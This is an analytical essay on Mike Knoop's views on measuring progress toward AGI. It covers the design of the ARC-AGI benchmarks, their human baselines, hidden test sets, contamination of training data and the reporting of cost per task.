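# Mike Knoop on how to measure progress toward AGI

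## Who Mike Knoop is and why he distrusts most AI benchmarks

Mike Knoop is a software entrepreneur and a critic of the way AI developers measure progress. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models' scores. Knoop thinks most benchmarks are of little use for measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

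Knoop co-founded Zapier, which sells software that lets people connect thousands of applications and automate work across them without programming. He ran its product and engineering teams until 2022. That January, a paper on chain-of-thought prompting showed that language models reason better when they write out intermediate steps. The result surprised Knoop enough that he left his executive post to do AI research at the company and find out whether the field was on course for AGI. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Francois Chollet*, that he then went back to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1), a set of puzzles he had first come across during the pandemic. The Google researcher François Chollet had published it in 2019. Knoop expected models to have caught up with people on it, as they had elsewhere, but their scores had barely improved. In June 2024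 he and Chollet launched ARC Prize, a yearly competition with a pool of over $1 million, half of it for the first team to score 85%. They turned it into a foundation in January 2025 and have also started an AI lab together, Ndea.

### What an ARC puzzle looks like

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of small grids of coloured squares, which a computer receives as digits from 0 to 9. A few pairs of grids each show an input and the output that some unstated rule produces from it. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new input. Here is an invented puzzle, smaller than most real ones, with 0 for an empty square:

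```
Pair 1             Pair 2             Test
in       out       in       out       in       out
0 2 0    0 0 0     4 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 6    ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 0 0     4 0 5    4 0 0     7 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 3    0 2 3     0 0 0    4 0 5     0 0 1    ? ? ?
```

The first pair fits at least two rules. Coloured squares might fall until something stops them, or the bottom row might collect one square of each colour while the rest vanish. The second pair shows that squares fall, because both 4s survive and one rests on the other. In the test, the 7 drops to the floor, the 1 stays where it is and the 6 lands on top of it, so the output rows from top to bottom are 0 0 0, 0 0 6 and 7 0 1.

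The digits are arbitrary. In *The ARC Prize*, a July 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Knoop explained that anyone could swap the colours for others and the puzzles would be just as solvable. A solver needs only what Chollet calls core knowledge, the sort a four-year-old has: an understanding that objects hold together and move, and a little counting and symmetry. Chollet meant every puzzle to have its own rule, so that a solver could not simply recall the answer to an earlier one, though he has since admitted to some repetition in the set. Knoop also pointed out that people look at a puzzle, think of perhaps three to five possible rules, and check those, rather than running through thousands.

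### Skill and intelligence

Chollet published the puzzles with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, and Knoop adopted almost all of its argument. The paper defines skill as how well a system performs a particular task, and intelligence as how efficiently the system acquires skill over a range of tasks. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, which reproduces the formal definition, the measure has to account for the knowledge a system brings to a task (its priors), the relevant information it picks up along the way (its experience), and how hard the tasks are to generalize to.

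Suppose a person learns a new card game in an evening, and a program needs ten million practice games to play it equally well. By Chollet's measure, the person is far more intelligent because they needed only a tiny fraction of the experience. If two of the rules then change, the person adjusts within a few hands, while the program may need another million games. Their scores on the original game wouldn't show this difference.

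Knoop's own version of the example uses real systems. In another 2024 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Zapier's Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, he said that AI had beaten people at chess, Go, poker and Diplomacy, but that nobody could simply retrain one of those systems for another game and engineers had to start again. This is an overstatement, because DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with a single algorithm in 2017. But it needed a separate training run of millions of games for each, so the point about efficiency still holds.

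The distinction also explains why Knoop rejects the best-known rival definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable work. He considers that a fine goal, but in 2024 he thought existing architectures might be close to meeting it. If so, meeting it would show more about what most people do at work than about general intelligence.

### The case against saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. By 2024 this was happening quickly. Knoop's usual examples were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which, Patel noted, leading models scored about 95%. Knoop's reason for not reading such scores as progress toward AGI comes down to a short argument:

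1. Most benchmarks score skill at a known kind of task.
2. Developers can buy that skill, with training data or built-in knowledge, without making the system any better at learning.
3. So a rising score need not mean progress toward AGI.

Few people dispute that exams like MMLU measure a language model's skill, but they disagree about how much of that skill comes from the examples its developers trained it on. Knoop told Sequoia Capital that large language models do "very high dimensional memorization", meaning that they store vast numbers of examples and apply them in slightly different settings. His best evidence was an experiment he described on The Cognitive Revolution. Researchers generated thousands of toy logic problems (if x then y, if y then z, x is true, is z?) by two different procedures, and trained a small language model on problems from one of them. The model solved every new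 problem from that procedure, so a benchmark built only with that procedure would have made it look like a perfect reasoner. On problems from the other procedure, which required exactly the same logic, its accuracy fell as the chains of deduction grew longer, eventually to below 50%.

Patel had evidence to the contrary. Scale AI had written new questions in the style of GSM8K, and while some models did much worse on them, the leading ones did as well as on the originals, so they evidently had not just memorized the answers. But Chollet's claim was that models store solution templates and fill in new numbers, and new questions of the same type would not expose that. Only a problem that fits none of the templates would, which is why he and Knoop put such weight on novelty.

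The conclusion is only that a rising score need not show progress. To argue that there had been none, Knoop needed a test of learning itself, and he believed ARC was the only one. The top score on its private test set had risen from about 20% in 2020 to 39% by July 2024, while ordinary people averaged about 85%, according to Chollet. Knoop told Sequoia Capital that the test's endurance was probably the strongest empirical evidence for Chollet's definition.

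That is a weak inference. A test can stay unsolved because it captures something deep or because few people are working on it, and Knoop himself reported that only one or two in ten of the researchers he asked had heard of ARC. He also granted on The Cognitive Revolution that someone with unlimited training could beat ARC by generating every conceivable puzzle and training a model on them all. Trial and error was fairly effective too, since the 2020 entrants all used some form of brute-force search and together solved 49% of the private set (ARC Prize, 2024). ARC was harder than MMLU to beat in these ways, but only by degree. It has since saturated as well, and Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams had scored above 85% on its harder successor.

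Chollet's benchmark stands apart because he first defined intelligence and then built tasks to fit the definition, so people could argue about whether the tasks fit and what a high score would mean. Low scores alone did not set it apart, since Knoop acknowledged that plenty of benchmarks had them in 2024.

### How a misleading picture steers research

Knoop thought the mistake also influenced where money and researchers went. If scores on familiar tests rise whenever developers add data and computing power, then adding more looks like the way to reach AGI. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gives figures of about $20 billion for new LLM startups in 2023–24 and about $200 million for startups pursuing AGI through new ideas. Its writer is almost certainly Knoop, as he mentions having talked with hundreds of Zapier's customers. Knoop had given The Cognitive Revolution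 much the same figures as his own rough count, and they depend a good deal on which companies he put in each group.

He also blamed secrecy. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came out of openly published work that passed from Google to a university group and back. OpenAI then built its GPT models on it. By 2024, OpenAI and Google were withholding the technical details of their best systems. Chollet went further in the Patel interview, saying OpenAI had set progress toward AGI back by perhaps five to ten years by ending open publication and drawing everyone into LLMs.

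The funding figures show a lopsided field, but not that the imbalance kept new ideas from appearing. Knoop conceded to Sequoia Capital that most of the big labs didn't really believe scale was enough and were working on new ideas internally, while the public story that scale was enough helped scare off competitors. One of those labs released a new idea three months after the prize opened.

### "Stalled", and what Knoop said later

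The 2024 home page of ARC Prize read, "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, disagreed in his introduction to Knoop's episode. He had used language models intensively for three years on practical projects, and their gains in reasoning and problem-solving, though incomplete, seemed to him "unmistakable". He did think it important that the best models of the day still struggled with ARC. But he had a looser idea of intelligence, the ability to succeed at a task for which nobody can write down an explicit procedure, and he was willing to credit a system that had needed heavy training to do so.

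Knoop was not there to answer the introduction, but he addressed its reasoning in the conversation. He said Labenz's definition would count a blind search through every possible program as intelligent, and people plainly don't think that way. Labenz then raised few-shot learning, a large model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Knoop doubted that "learning" was the right word. He suggested that a larger model needs fewer examples in the prompt because it took in more of them during training. Labenz cited research that had found models carrying out something like a learning algorithm internally as they read their examples, and Knoop partly conceded the point. He said language models clearly do generalize, and more than anything before them, but they had not got better at it since the transformer arrived in 2017. He guessed that current architectures would reach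 at most 50 or 60% on ARC. Labenz said he would bet against that.

Later results partly supported both men. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. ARC Prize's R1 analysis gives the scores on ARC-AGI-1: 5% for GPT-4o, which the writer calls the pinnacle of years of pure scaling, between 20 and 35% for o1 depending on how much computing it used, and 76 and 88% for two settings of o3-preview, which OpenAI announced that December. Knoop could fairly say that scale alone had produced the 5% and a new idea had produced the rest, while Labenz could say that the new idea was a way of training and running language models, the systems that were supposed to have stalled. Knoop had partly anticipated this. In the logic experiment, researchers had also set the model's internal weights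 by hand and got perfect accuracy, which he took to mean that the architecture might be good enough and the training method at fault.

He changed his mind quickly and publicly. ARC Prize's December 2024 results post, written in the first person and probably by Knoop, says AGI progress is "no longer stalled" and calls o1 the biggest leap in generalization in a commercial model since GPT-2 in 2019. The writer gives ARC Prize part of the credit for the change of mood. That seems generous in the case of o1, since Knoop's interviewers at Sequoia Capital were already asking him in June about the labs' work on letting models compute for longer before answering.

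A year later Knoop went further, calling reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs" in the 2025 results post (ARC Prize, 2025). The post's writer thanks "my cofounder" Chollet, so it must be Knoop. He kept a narrower form of his old complaint. He wrote that reasoning models could now reliably automate a task if the underlying model knew the subject well and something could check the answers. But how well they reasoned still depended on what they knew, which he did not think was true of people. Separating reasoning from knowledge would take new ideas, and new benchmarks to show when those ideas had arrived. He was then preparing one such benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. It came out in March 2026, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

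## Tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard

Knoop and the ARC Prize Foundation require the tasks in every version of their benchmark to be easy for humans and hard for AI. In its account of the series, ARC Prize explains that the human mind is the only known example of general intelligence, so it has to serve as the reference point. The best AI systems have trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If they still can't do a task that ordinary people can do without special knowledge, they are probably missing something other than knowledge.

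Tests of expert knowledge, by contrast, are hard for most people. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which call for graduate-level training in fields from mathematics to the humanities (University of Sydney, 2026). Most people would fail nearly all of them, so a model's low score can't show that it lacks something people have. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, calls such questions "Ph.D.-plus-plus" problems. In *AI's Achilles Heel*, a 2025 Scientific American interview, he said he already knew AI was better than him at many things, but that it lacked a human's power to generalize.

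The argument has a weak spot. Not everything people find easy belongs to general intelligence. Catching a ball is easy because evolution gave people good eyes and fast reflexes, and a machine without them could still be an excellent learner. ARC's designers guard against this by keeping to core knowledge, but a person takes in a coloured grid at a glance, while a language model usually receives it as rows of digits. Some of the gap could be a matter of eyesight. One of the papers that earned an honourable mention in the 2025 prize has the title *ARC-AGI is a Vision Problem!*

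Google DeepMind has proposed a much broader comparison with people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would test an AI system on many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report what share of those adults the system outperforms. Like Knoop, they think the tasks should be hidden and should include some that people find easy and AI finds hard, but they also want tasks that stretch people to their limits.

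A system could master ARC and still be worse than most adults at reading a social situation, and only a profile of this kind would show that. So far, though, the profile is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the available tests of attention, metacognition, social cognition and learning, and learning is what Knoop most wants to measure.

### What "easy for humans" means

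The evidence that people could solve the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 came from two testers, who scored 97% and 98%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study for the second version, with 407 participants, most of them tested at a venue in San Diego. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved, and worked alone on randomly assigned puzzles. Their performance had no clear relationship with their occupation or their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles, which is good evidence that the puzzles don't depend on special training.

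People quote different averages from the study. Participants solved 62% of everything they attempted, but that includes many puzzles the designers later threw out. On the puzzles they kept, the figure is 66%, or 75% if the results are grouped by puzzle (a puzzle can have more than one grid to fill in). Kamradt gives 66% as the average person's score. A figure of 60% also circulated in spring 2025, while testing was still under way. All of these figures may slightly understate people's ability, because the researchers counted any puzzle that someone looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt.

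The Foundation also describes ARC-AGI-2 as 100% solvable by humans, because at least two people solved every puzzle. The two statements are compatible. Suppose five people try three puzzles:

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve | Solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
| Puzzle 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 3 |
| Puzzle 3 | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | 2 |

Each person solves two puzzles out of three, so the average score is 67%. But every puzzle has at least two solvers, so the group scores 100%.

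Requiring only two solvers is also lenient. Between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. If ten people try a puzzle that only 30% of the public can solve, the chance that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 85%. A puzzle that most people fail would therefore usually pass as "easy for humans". ARC-AGI-3 also requires two solvers out of ten. Calling the puzzles "easy" is generous, because the study shows only that some ordinary people can solve each one without preparation. That is still notable, since the best AI systems scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025.

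The fair human standard depends on the question. For Knoop's definition of AGI, which covers any skill a human can learn, the group's 100% is reasonable, because a single solver proves that a human mind can do the task. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) defend a similar standard for ARC-AGI-1. They gave each puzzle to about ten people online and found that 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. They compare this best human performance to the expert play that AI had to match in chess and Go.

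But the group standard is too harsh for judging whether a system has reached the level of a person. A model that scored 80% on ARC-AGI-2 would be well ahead of the average participant but 20 points below the group standard. The choice of standard matters a great deal once scores pass 60%, though it made no difference when AI scored 3%. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting where a system falls in the range of human scores, which would avoid having to choose.

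### When nobody can find a gap

In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". Knoop quoted this a year later in ARC Prize's 2025 results post and turned it into a method. The method is to build a test around the gap between people and AI, watch AI close it, find out what AI still can't do, and build the next test, until there is no gap left.

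Knoop argued for working this way because no fixed test stays good for long. Even hidden tasks lose some of their value once developers have trained their models on enough similar material. So every year, the people who run a benchmark have to study the technology closely and change the test to keep up with it. Knoop added that the most useful benchmarks come from teams that want to drive progress. This may be true, but such a team also has an interest in finding another gap to announce.

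Anyone who picks tasks that current AI fails will find a gap between people and AI at first. Humanity's Last Exam tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model could answer, so low scores at launch were guaranteed. The Foundation selected against AI less directly for ARC-AGI-2. It screened puzzles by testing them on people, but it also designed them to defeat brute-force search and to include things that had given AI trouble, such as symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out within the puzzle.

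In July 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was still under 8%, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* suggested that the whole gap might be "a fleeting artifact" that would vanish once models had better memory or more skill at games with unknown rules. Two months later, a model scored above 99%.

Knoop argues that tasks AI fails are easy to find, since any unsolved problem will do. It is harder to find tasks that AI fails but ordinary people can do, and the gap is meaningful only if people have been tested. But a low AI score at launch is not very informative by itself. How long the gap lasts and how hard the designers had to look for it are more informative.

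Failing to find a gap is ambiguous too, because the designers may have run out of ideas, time or money. ARC tasks all use coloured grids, and a participant must be able to finish within a session. Nobody has tested in this way whether an AI system could learn a trade over six months alongside a human apprentice. Kamradt's version of the rule is more careful. He told Scientific American that AGI has not arrived as long as ARC Prize "or humanity in general" can still find such problems. That makes the search as wide as possible, but it also means nobody could ever declare it finished. The rule works much better for showing that a system is not AGI, which takes one good counterexample, than for showing that it is.

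Chollet's wording may even be too strict. A future system that could learn every job but misjudged one kind of optical illusion would not count as AGI under it, though few people would care about the name by then.

### How long each version lasted

The gaps have been closing faster. The dates below come from ARC Prize's announcements, its running list of scores, *Results*, and the o3-preview result from 2024.

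| Version | Released | Early top score | A score above 85% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (2020) | 88%, December 2024 | about 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (May 2025) | 89.2%, by June 2026 | under 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (at launch) | 99.95%, September 2026 | just over 5 months |

The last figure depends on OpenAI's own system for keeping track of its model's reasoning. With the same setup for every developer, no model had passed 85% by early December 2026.

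Some of the acceleration is real progress in AI, but the table exaggerates it. ARC-AGI-1 was little known for most of its five years, with small prizes and few researchers working on it. By December 2025, according to Knoop, all four leading American labs were reporting ARC scores when they released models. Unlike ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-3 therefore had strong competitors working on it from its first day.

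The shorter lifetimes also make the stopping rule less reliable. Chollet and his colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021 and released it more than three years later. If a test takes longer to build than AI takes to beat it, the Foundation will at times have no gap to show, even if one exists. That has arguably been the case since September 2026. Nobody at ARC Prize takes this to mean that AGI has arrived, and they are right not to, but an outsider who applied the rule mechanically might.

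### Does ARC predict useful AI?

In a March 2026 interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), Knoop also argued that the ARC series identifies gaps in AI's capabilities before those capabilities become economically useful. AI could not beat ARC-AGI-1 until reasoning models arrived, and by his account it beat ARC-AGI-2 when models that could work as coding agents appeared in November and December 2025.

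The evidence that ARC-AGI-1 gave early warning of important new models is fairly good. The score of OpenAI's o3-preview jumped in December 2024, months before the public could use o3, and the model did belong to an important new class. But the warning was short, because OpenAI had been selling access to o1, the first model in that class, since September.

The evidence for ARC-AGI-2 is weaker. Knoop's results post gives the top scores on 5 December 2025 as 37.6% for a commercial model and 54% for a system that another company had built on top of one. Both were below the average participant's 66%. Scores had risen quickly, from 3% in May, but coding agents had already arrived when the test was only about half solved, so the scores rose alongside the new capability rather than ahead of it. The Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which lists Knoop among its contributors, makes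 a more modest claim that is easier to defend, crediting the two tests with "signaling and quantifying" the arrival of these advances.

Knoop's post mentions that reasoning systems also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned a perfect score at a world programming contest. If those results showed the same progress at the same time, ARC added less to what people knew.

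ARC also missed a large capability. ChatGPT gained well over a hundred million users while language models of its kind were scoring close to zero on ARC-AGI-1. Knoop could fairly reply that ARC tracks generality and that those models were useful without being general, but he would then have to give up the idea that ARC can be used to predict what will be economically useful.

The claim is hard to judge from two cases, both matched to events afterwards. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test because Knoop said beforehand that success on it would probably signal agents that can work effectively in open-ended areas they have never seen. Models have now succeeded on it. If companies still have to build special software and training for each new kind of work a year or two from now, that will count against his claim. So would a broad new capability that arrived without a change in ARC scores.

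Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team has linked the skills ARC-AGI-3 tests to this year's AI proofs in mathematics, including that of the Riemann hypothesis. The proofs are extraordinary, but they don't settle whether AI needed those skills to produce them. A computer can check a formal proof, and in December 2025, before the full release of ARC-AGI-3, Knoop already thought AI could automate checkable work in familiar subjects.

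### Google looks for easy tasks

On 24 November 2026, Google published a separate test of whether AI still fails at simple things. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started from social-media posts in which people had caught new models making silly mistakes, sorted the mistakes into types, and wrote new questions of each type. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

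A question qualified only if people could solve it with common sense or ordinary perception and if a failure by a leading model would look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. Kelly and colleagues then grouped the 544 prompts into families, each with an original question and three close variants.

The five best of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they got every family right at least once. But their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly on all four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

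Some drop was inevitable when models had to give sixteen correct answers in a row. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would do this only about 61% of the time. The top models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

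This partly supports Knoop. In the same year that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, researchers could still find questions that most people would think trivial but the best models sometimes got wrong. This gap differs from the one ARC was built around, because the models can do these tasks some of the time and their weakness seems to be more in seeing than in learning. People also miscount mugs, so whether this counts as a gap under Chollet's rule depends on how well people would do if they too had to be right sixteen times out of sixteen.

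The gap on text may already have closed. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human baseline of 83.7%, based on only nine people. The team used to say on its website that this baseline beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed that sentence out.

Google is also running a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for members of the public who find tasks that leading models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This is a sensible response to the worry that a few designers might miss something, and it is closer to Kamradt's search by "humanity in general" than anything ARC Prize has run.

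### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

Faisal reports that the Foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, will instead address what the organizers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones, and that they hope to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. ARC Prize had already written in September, in a post that Knoop reviewed, that it was exploring ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and self-improving AI.

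There is probably a gap here. In December 2025, Knoop said that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were in the realm of science fiction. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make that look too pessimistic, though they mostly answered questions that people had already posed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, concludes from early evidence that it cannot yet do so.

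It is much less clear that invention is easy for people. In its account of the series, ARC Prize describes open-ended innovation as something only humans can do. That is true of humanity as a whole, but few people ever produce an idea that is new to science. A test at that level would compare AI with a small number of exceptional people, much as Humanity's Last Exam does, and would abandon the principle that set ARC apart, which was to use tasks that people find easy.

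Nearly everyone can invent in small ways, such as making up a game for a bored child or fixing something with whatever is in the kitchen drawer. A test built on this could stay true to the principle, but it would be hard to score. An ARC grid is either right or wrong, whereas Burnell and colleagues point out that judging the quality of a new idea is highly subjective. The Foundation would need tasks with many possible solutions that nobody has thought of in advance, and a reliable way to tell which of them work. It would also need to try the tasks on ordinary people, as it did with ARC-AGI-2, and find that most of them can come up with something.

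## Hidden tests and reported costs

Even on well-chosen tasks, a high score is weak evidence of learning if the system has already practised on those tasks or if its developers spent a great deal of money on each answer. Knoop therefore requires that the system be tested on tasks it has never seen, and that anyone who reports a score also report what the run cost.

### Who sees which tasks

Anyone can download the public ARC tasks and train a system on them. The private set is open only to a few trusted people. Contest entries run on it with no internet connection, so the tasks can't leak, through Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The semi-private set is for testing companies' models. In ARC-AGI-2, the semi-private and private sets have 120 tasks each, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, the Foundation's technical report on that year's contest (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues,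 2026).

A company like OpenAI won't hand over its model for an offline test, so ARC Prize has to send each puzzle over the internet to the company's servers, which then have a full copy. ARC Prize doesn't send the answers, but a dishonest company could save the puzzles, pay people to solve them and train its next model on the results. ARC Prize makes every company agree to keep no data, and it turns off web search so that a model can't leak a puzzle to other sites. It still acknowledges in its testing policy that some leakage is possible, and one of its defences is to release a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

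Even a test set kept offline can leak information through its scores. In December 2024, Knoop pointed out in his results post for ARC Prize (2024) that ARC-AGI-1's private set had only 100 tasks, hadn't changed since 2019, and had been used to score about 10,000 submissions. Suppose 1,000 different systems would each solve half of all such puzzles in the long run. On a set of 100, luck typically moves a score by about 5 points, and the luckiest of the 1,000 would score around 66%. Entrants who copy that system and adjust it to raise its score are partly fitting it to those 100 puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) dealt with this by showing teams only their semi-private scores during the contest and reporting private scores once, after it closed.

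### Knowledge overfitting

In December 2025 Knoop argued that hiding the tasks was no longer enough. Hiding them stops a model from memorizing the answers, but reasoning models can also adapt what they know to slightly different problems. If the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, a model that has trained on a lot of similar material can do well on the hidden tasks without having seen any of them, and its score will partly reflect that training. The technical report calls this knowledge overfitting.

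His evidence came from testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model. The prompt contained grids of digits and never mentioned ARC or colours, but in its reasoning the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)". ARC's designers use those colours to display those digits. The model is very unlikely to have guessed them. Even if it knew the ten colours but not which digit each belonged to, it would guess both correctly only one time in 90.

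This is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included a lot of ARC material. This isn't necessarily improper, because the public tasks and many discussions of them are online, and companies train on much of the internet. OpenAI told ARC Prize in 2024 that it had trained an early version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. Knoop wrote in his post that he couldn't tell whether the overfitting was deliberate.

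The colours don't show how much the training raised Gemini's score. Knowing that 3 is green doesn't help anyone solve a puzzle, since the colours are arbitrary. Having seen many worked examples of the kinds of rule ARC uses might help, and Knoop believed it did, though he admitted he was not sure by how much. Researchers could rewrite the hidden puzzles so that they no longer look like ARC, perhaps as lists of coloured positions, and compare the scores. A large drop would suggest that the model relied on the familiar format. But a model that relied on familiar types of rule might still do well, and only puzzles with unfamiliar types of rule would reveal that.

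Contest teams also benefit from practice material, which they make deliberately. NVARC, the Nvidia team that won the 2025 contest, relied heavily on artificial puzzles it had generated for training. Knoop had already conceded in 2024 that enough of these puzzles could beat ARC.

His remedy was to make the hidden tasks differ in kind from the public ones, as the Foundation did with the games in ARC-AGI-3. According to TBPN Digest, he wanted to stop companies from recording the public games, extracting patterns and feeding those to a model before the real test. But this difference also makes it harder to catch a system that has merely memorized the public tasks. When outsiders submit a system, ARC Prize compares its public and semi-private scores, and a large gap counts against it. The Foundation accepts a gap of at most 3 points for ARC-AGI-2, because the two sets are so alike, but has to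 allow 15 for ARC-AGI-3.

### The price of secrecy

Outsiders can't inspect a hidden test, so only the organizers can find out whether it contains a wrong answer or a puzzle with two defensible solutions. Problems with a test can last for years. In a 2024 post, five years after ARC-AGI-1 came out, Knoop reported that its public, semi-private and private sets apparently differed in how hard people found them, which made it tricky to compare scores across sets.

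Outsiders also depend on the organizers to run the test at all. In February 2026 the AI company Imbue (2026) reported a score of 95% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Its system used Gemini 3.1 Pro to modify candidate programs repeatedly and kept the more promising ones. When Imbue submitted the system for semi-private testing, it learned that the Foundation had paused new outside submissions. Without the hidden test, nobody could tell whether the score reflected a real advance or a lot of practice.

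The Foundation tries to make up for the secrecy by publishing its testing code and the models' results on public tasks. Three academics, including the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, review its methods, though not each result. The Foundation accepts donations from AI labs, discloses them, and says that donors get no access to the hidden tasks and no influence over testing. Readers have to take some of this on trust, but that still seems better than relying on scores on public tasks, which any developer can raise by training on the answers.

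### The o3 preview and its bill

Knoop's second condition, a stated cost, became hard to ignore in December 2024, when the Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3. At OpenAI's direction, it ran the model on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 at two levels of compute. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Chollet wrote it, although the later technical report credits both him and Knoop.

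| | Less computing | More computing |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Bill for 100 puzzles | $2,680 | $456,000 |
| Cost per puzzle | about $27 | $4,560 |

A "sample" is one run of the model on a puzzle. The extra computing raised the score by 11.8 points and added about $453,000 to the bill, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

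The second run used the same model with far more attempts, but someone who saw only the two scores might think it showed a more intelligent system. Chollet still called o3 a genuine breakthrough and didn't dismiss the result as brute force. From then on the Foundation required a measure of efficiency with every score, starting with cost until the industry could agree on something better.

### Plotting accuracy against cost

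ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* ranks systems and plots each one's score against its cost per task. The best systems combine a high score with a low cost. Lines join a single model's results at different reasoning settings, and they usually flatten as the model spends longer thinking and gains less from it.

Knoop has given several reasons for judging systems this way. One is that a system that spent $50 million to do an hour of human work would be of little use to anyone, even if it counted as AGI. He also wants to stop companies from overwhelming a test with computing power and presenting the result as progress. Finally, he regards efficiency as a "root concept in measuring intelligence", a view that follows from Chollet's definition.

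Knoop reported in 2024 that contestants who could use the leading commercial models and about 1,000 times the computing budget had made much the same progress as those limited to Kaggle's hardware. The best score with the larger budget was 53.6%, compared with 55.5% on Kaggle, though the hidden sets were different. These early results suggested that ideas mattered more than money. Two weeks later, the o3 preview easily beat both scores, which took a new kind of model and, at the higher setting, a great deal of money.

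Reported costs make it possible to calculate the cost per solved task for the main ARC-AGI-2 results of 2025. This is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved, since failed tasks also cost money. The contest winner spent $0.20 per task and solved 24% of the tasks, so each solved task cost about 83 cents.

| System | Hidden set | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
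| NVARC (contest winner) | Private | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Semi-private | 54% | about $30 | about $56 |

NVARC ran on different puzzles from the other two, so the comparison is only approximate. Its cost also covers only computing, while ARC Prize bases the cost of commercial models on what their makers charge customers.

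Comparing Gemini 3 Pro with and without software from the startup Poetiq avoids both problems. The software has the model propose an answer, check it and revise it. On its own, the model scored 31% at $0.81 a task, or $2.61 per solved task. With the software, it scored 54% at about $31 a task. Each additional solved task therefore cost about $131, fifty times as much as each task the model solved on its own.

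Cost per solved task can be misleading by itself because it favours systems that solve only the easiest puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 a task. That is about a fortieth of a cent per solved task, but the program can't solve the other 87% at any price. A graph of score against cost shows this limit, unlike a single ratio.

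### What the dollar figure leaves out

A cost in dollars depends on the seller's prices. OpenAI had not set a price for the o3 preview, so ARC Prize used the prices of other OpenAI models, and twice changed the prices it used. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024) reported in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles had cost $6,677. ARC Prize's page now lists $66,772 for that run.

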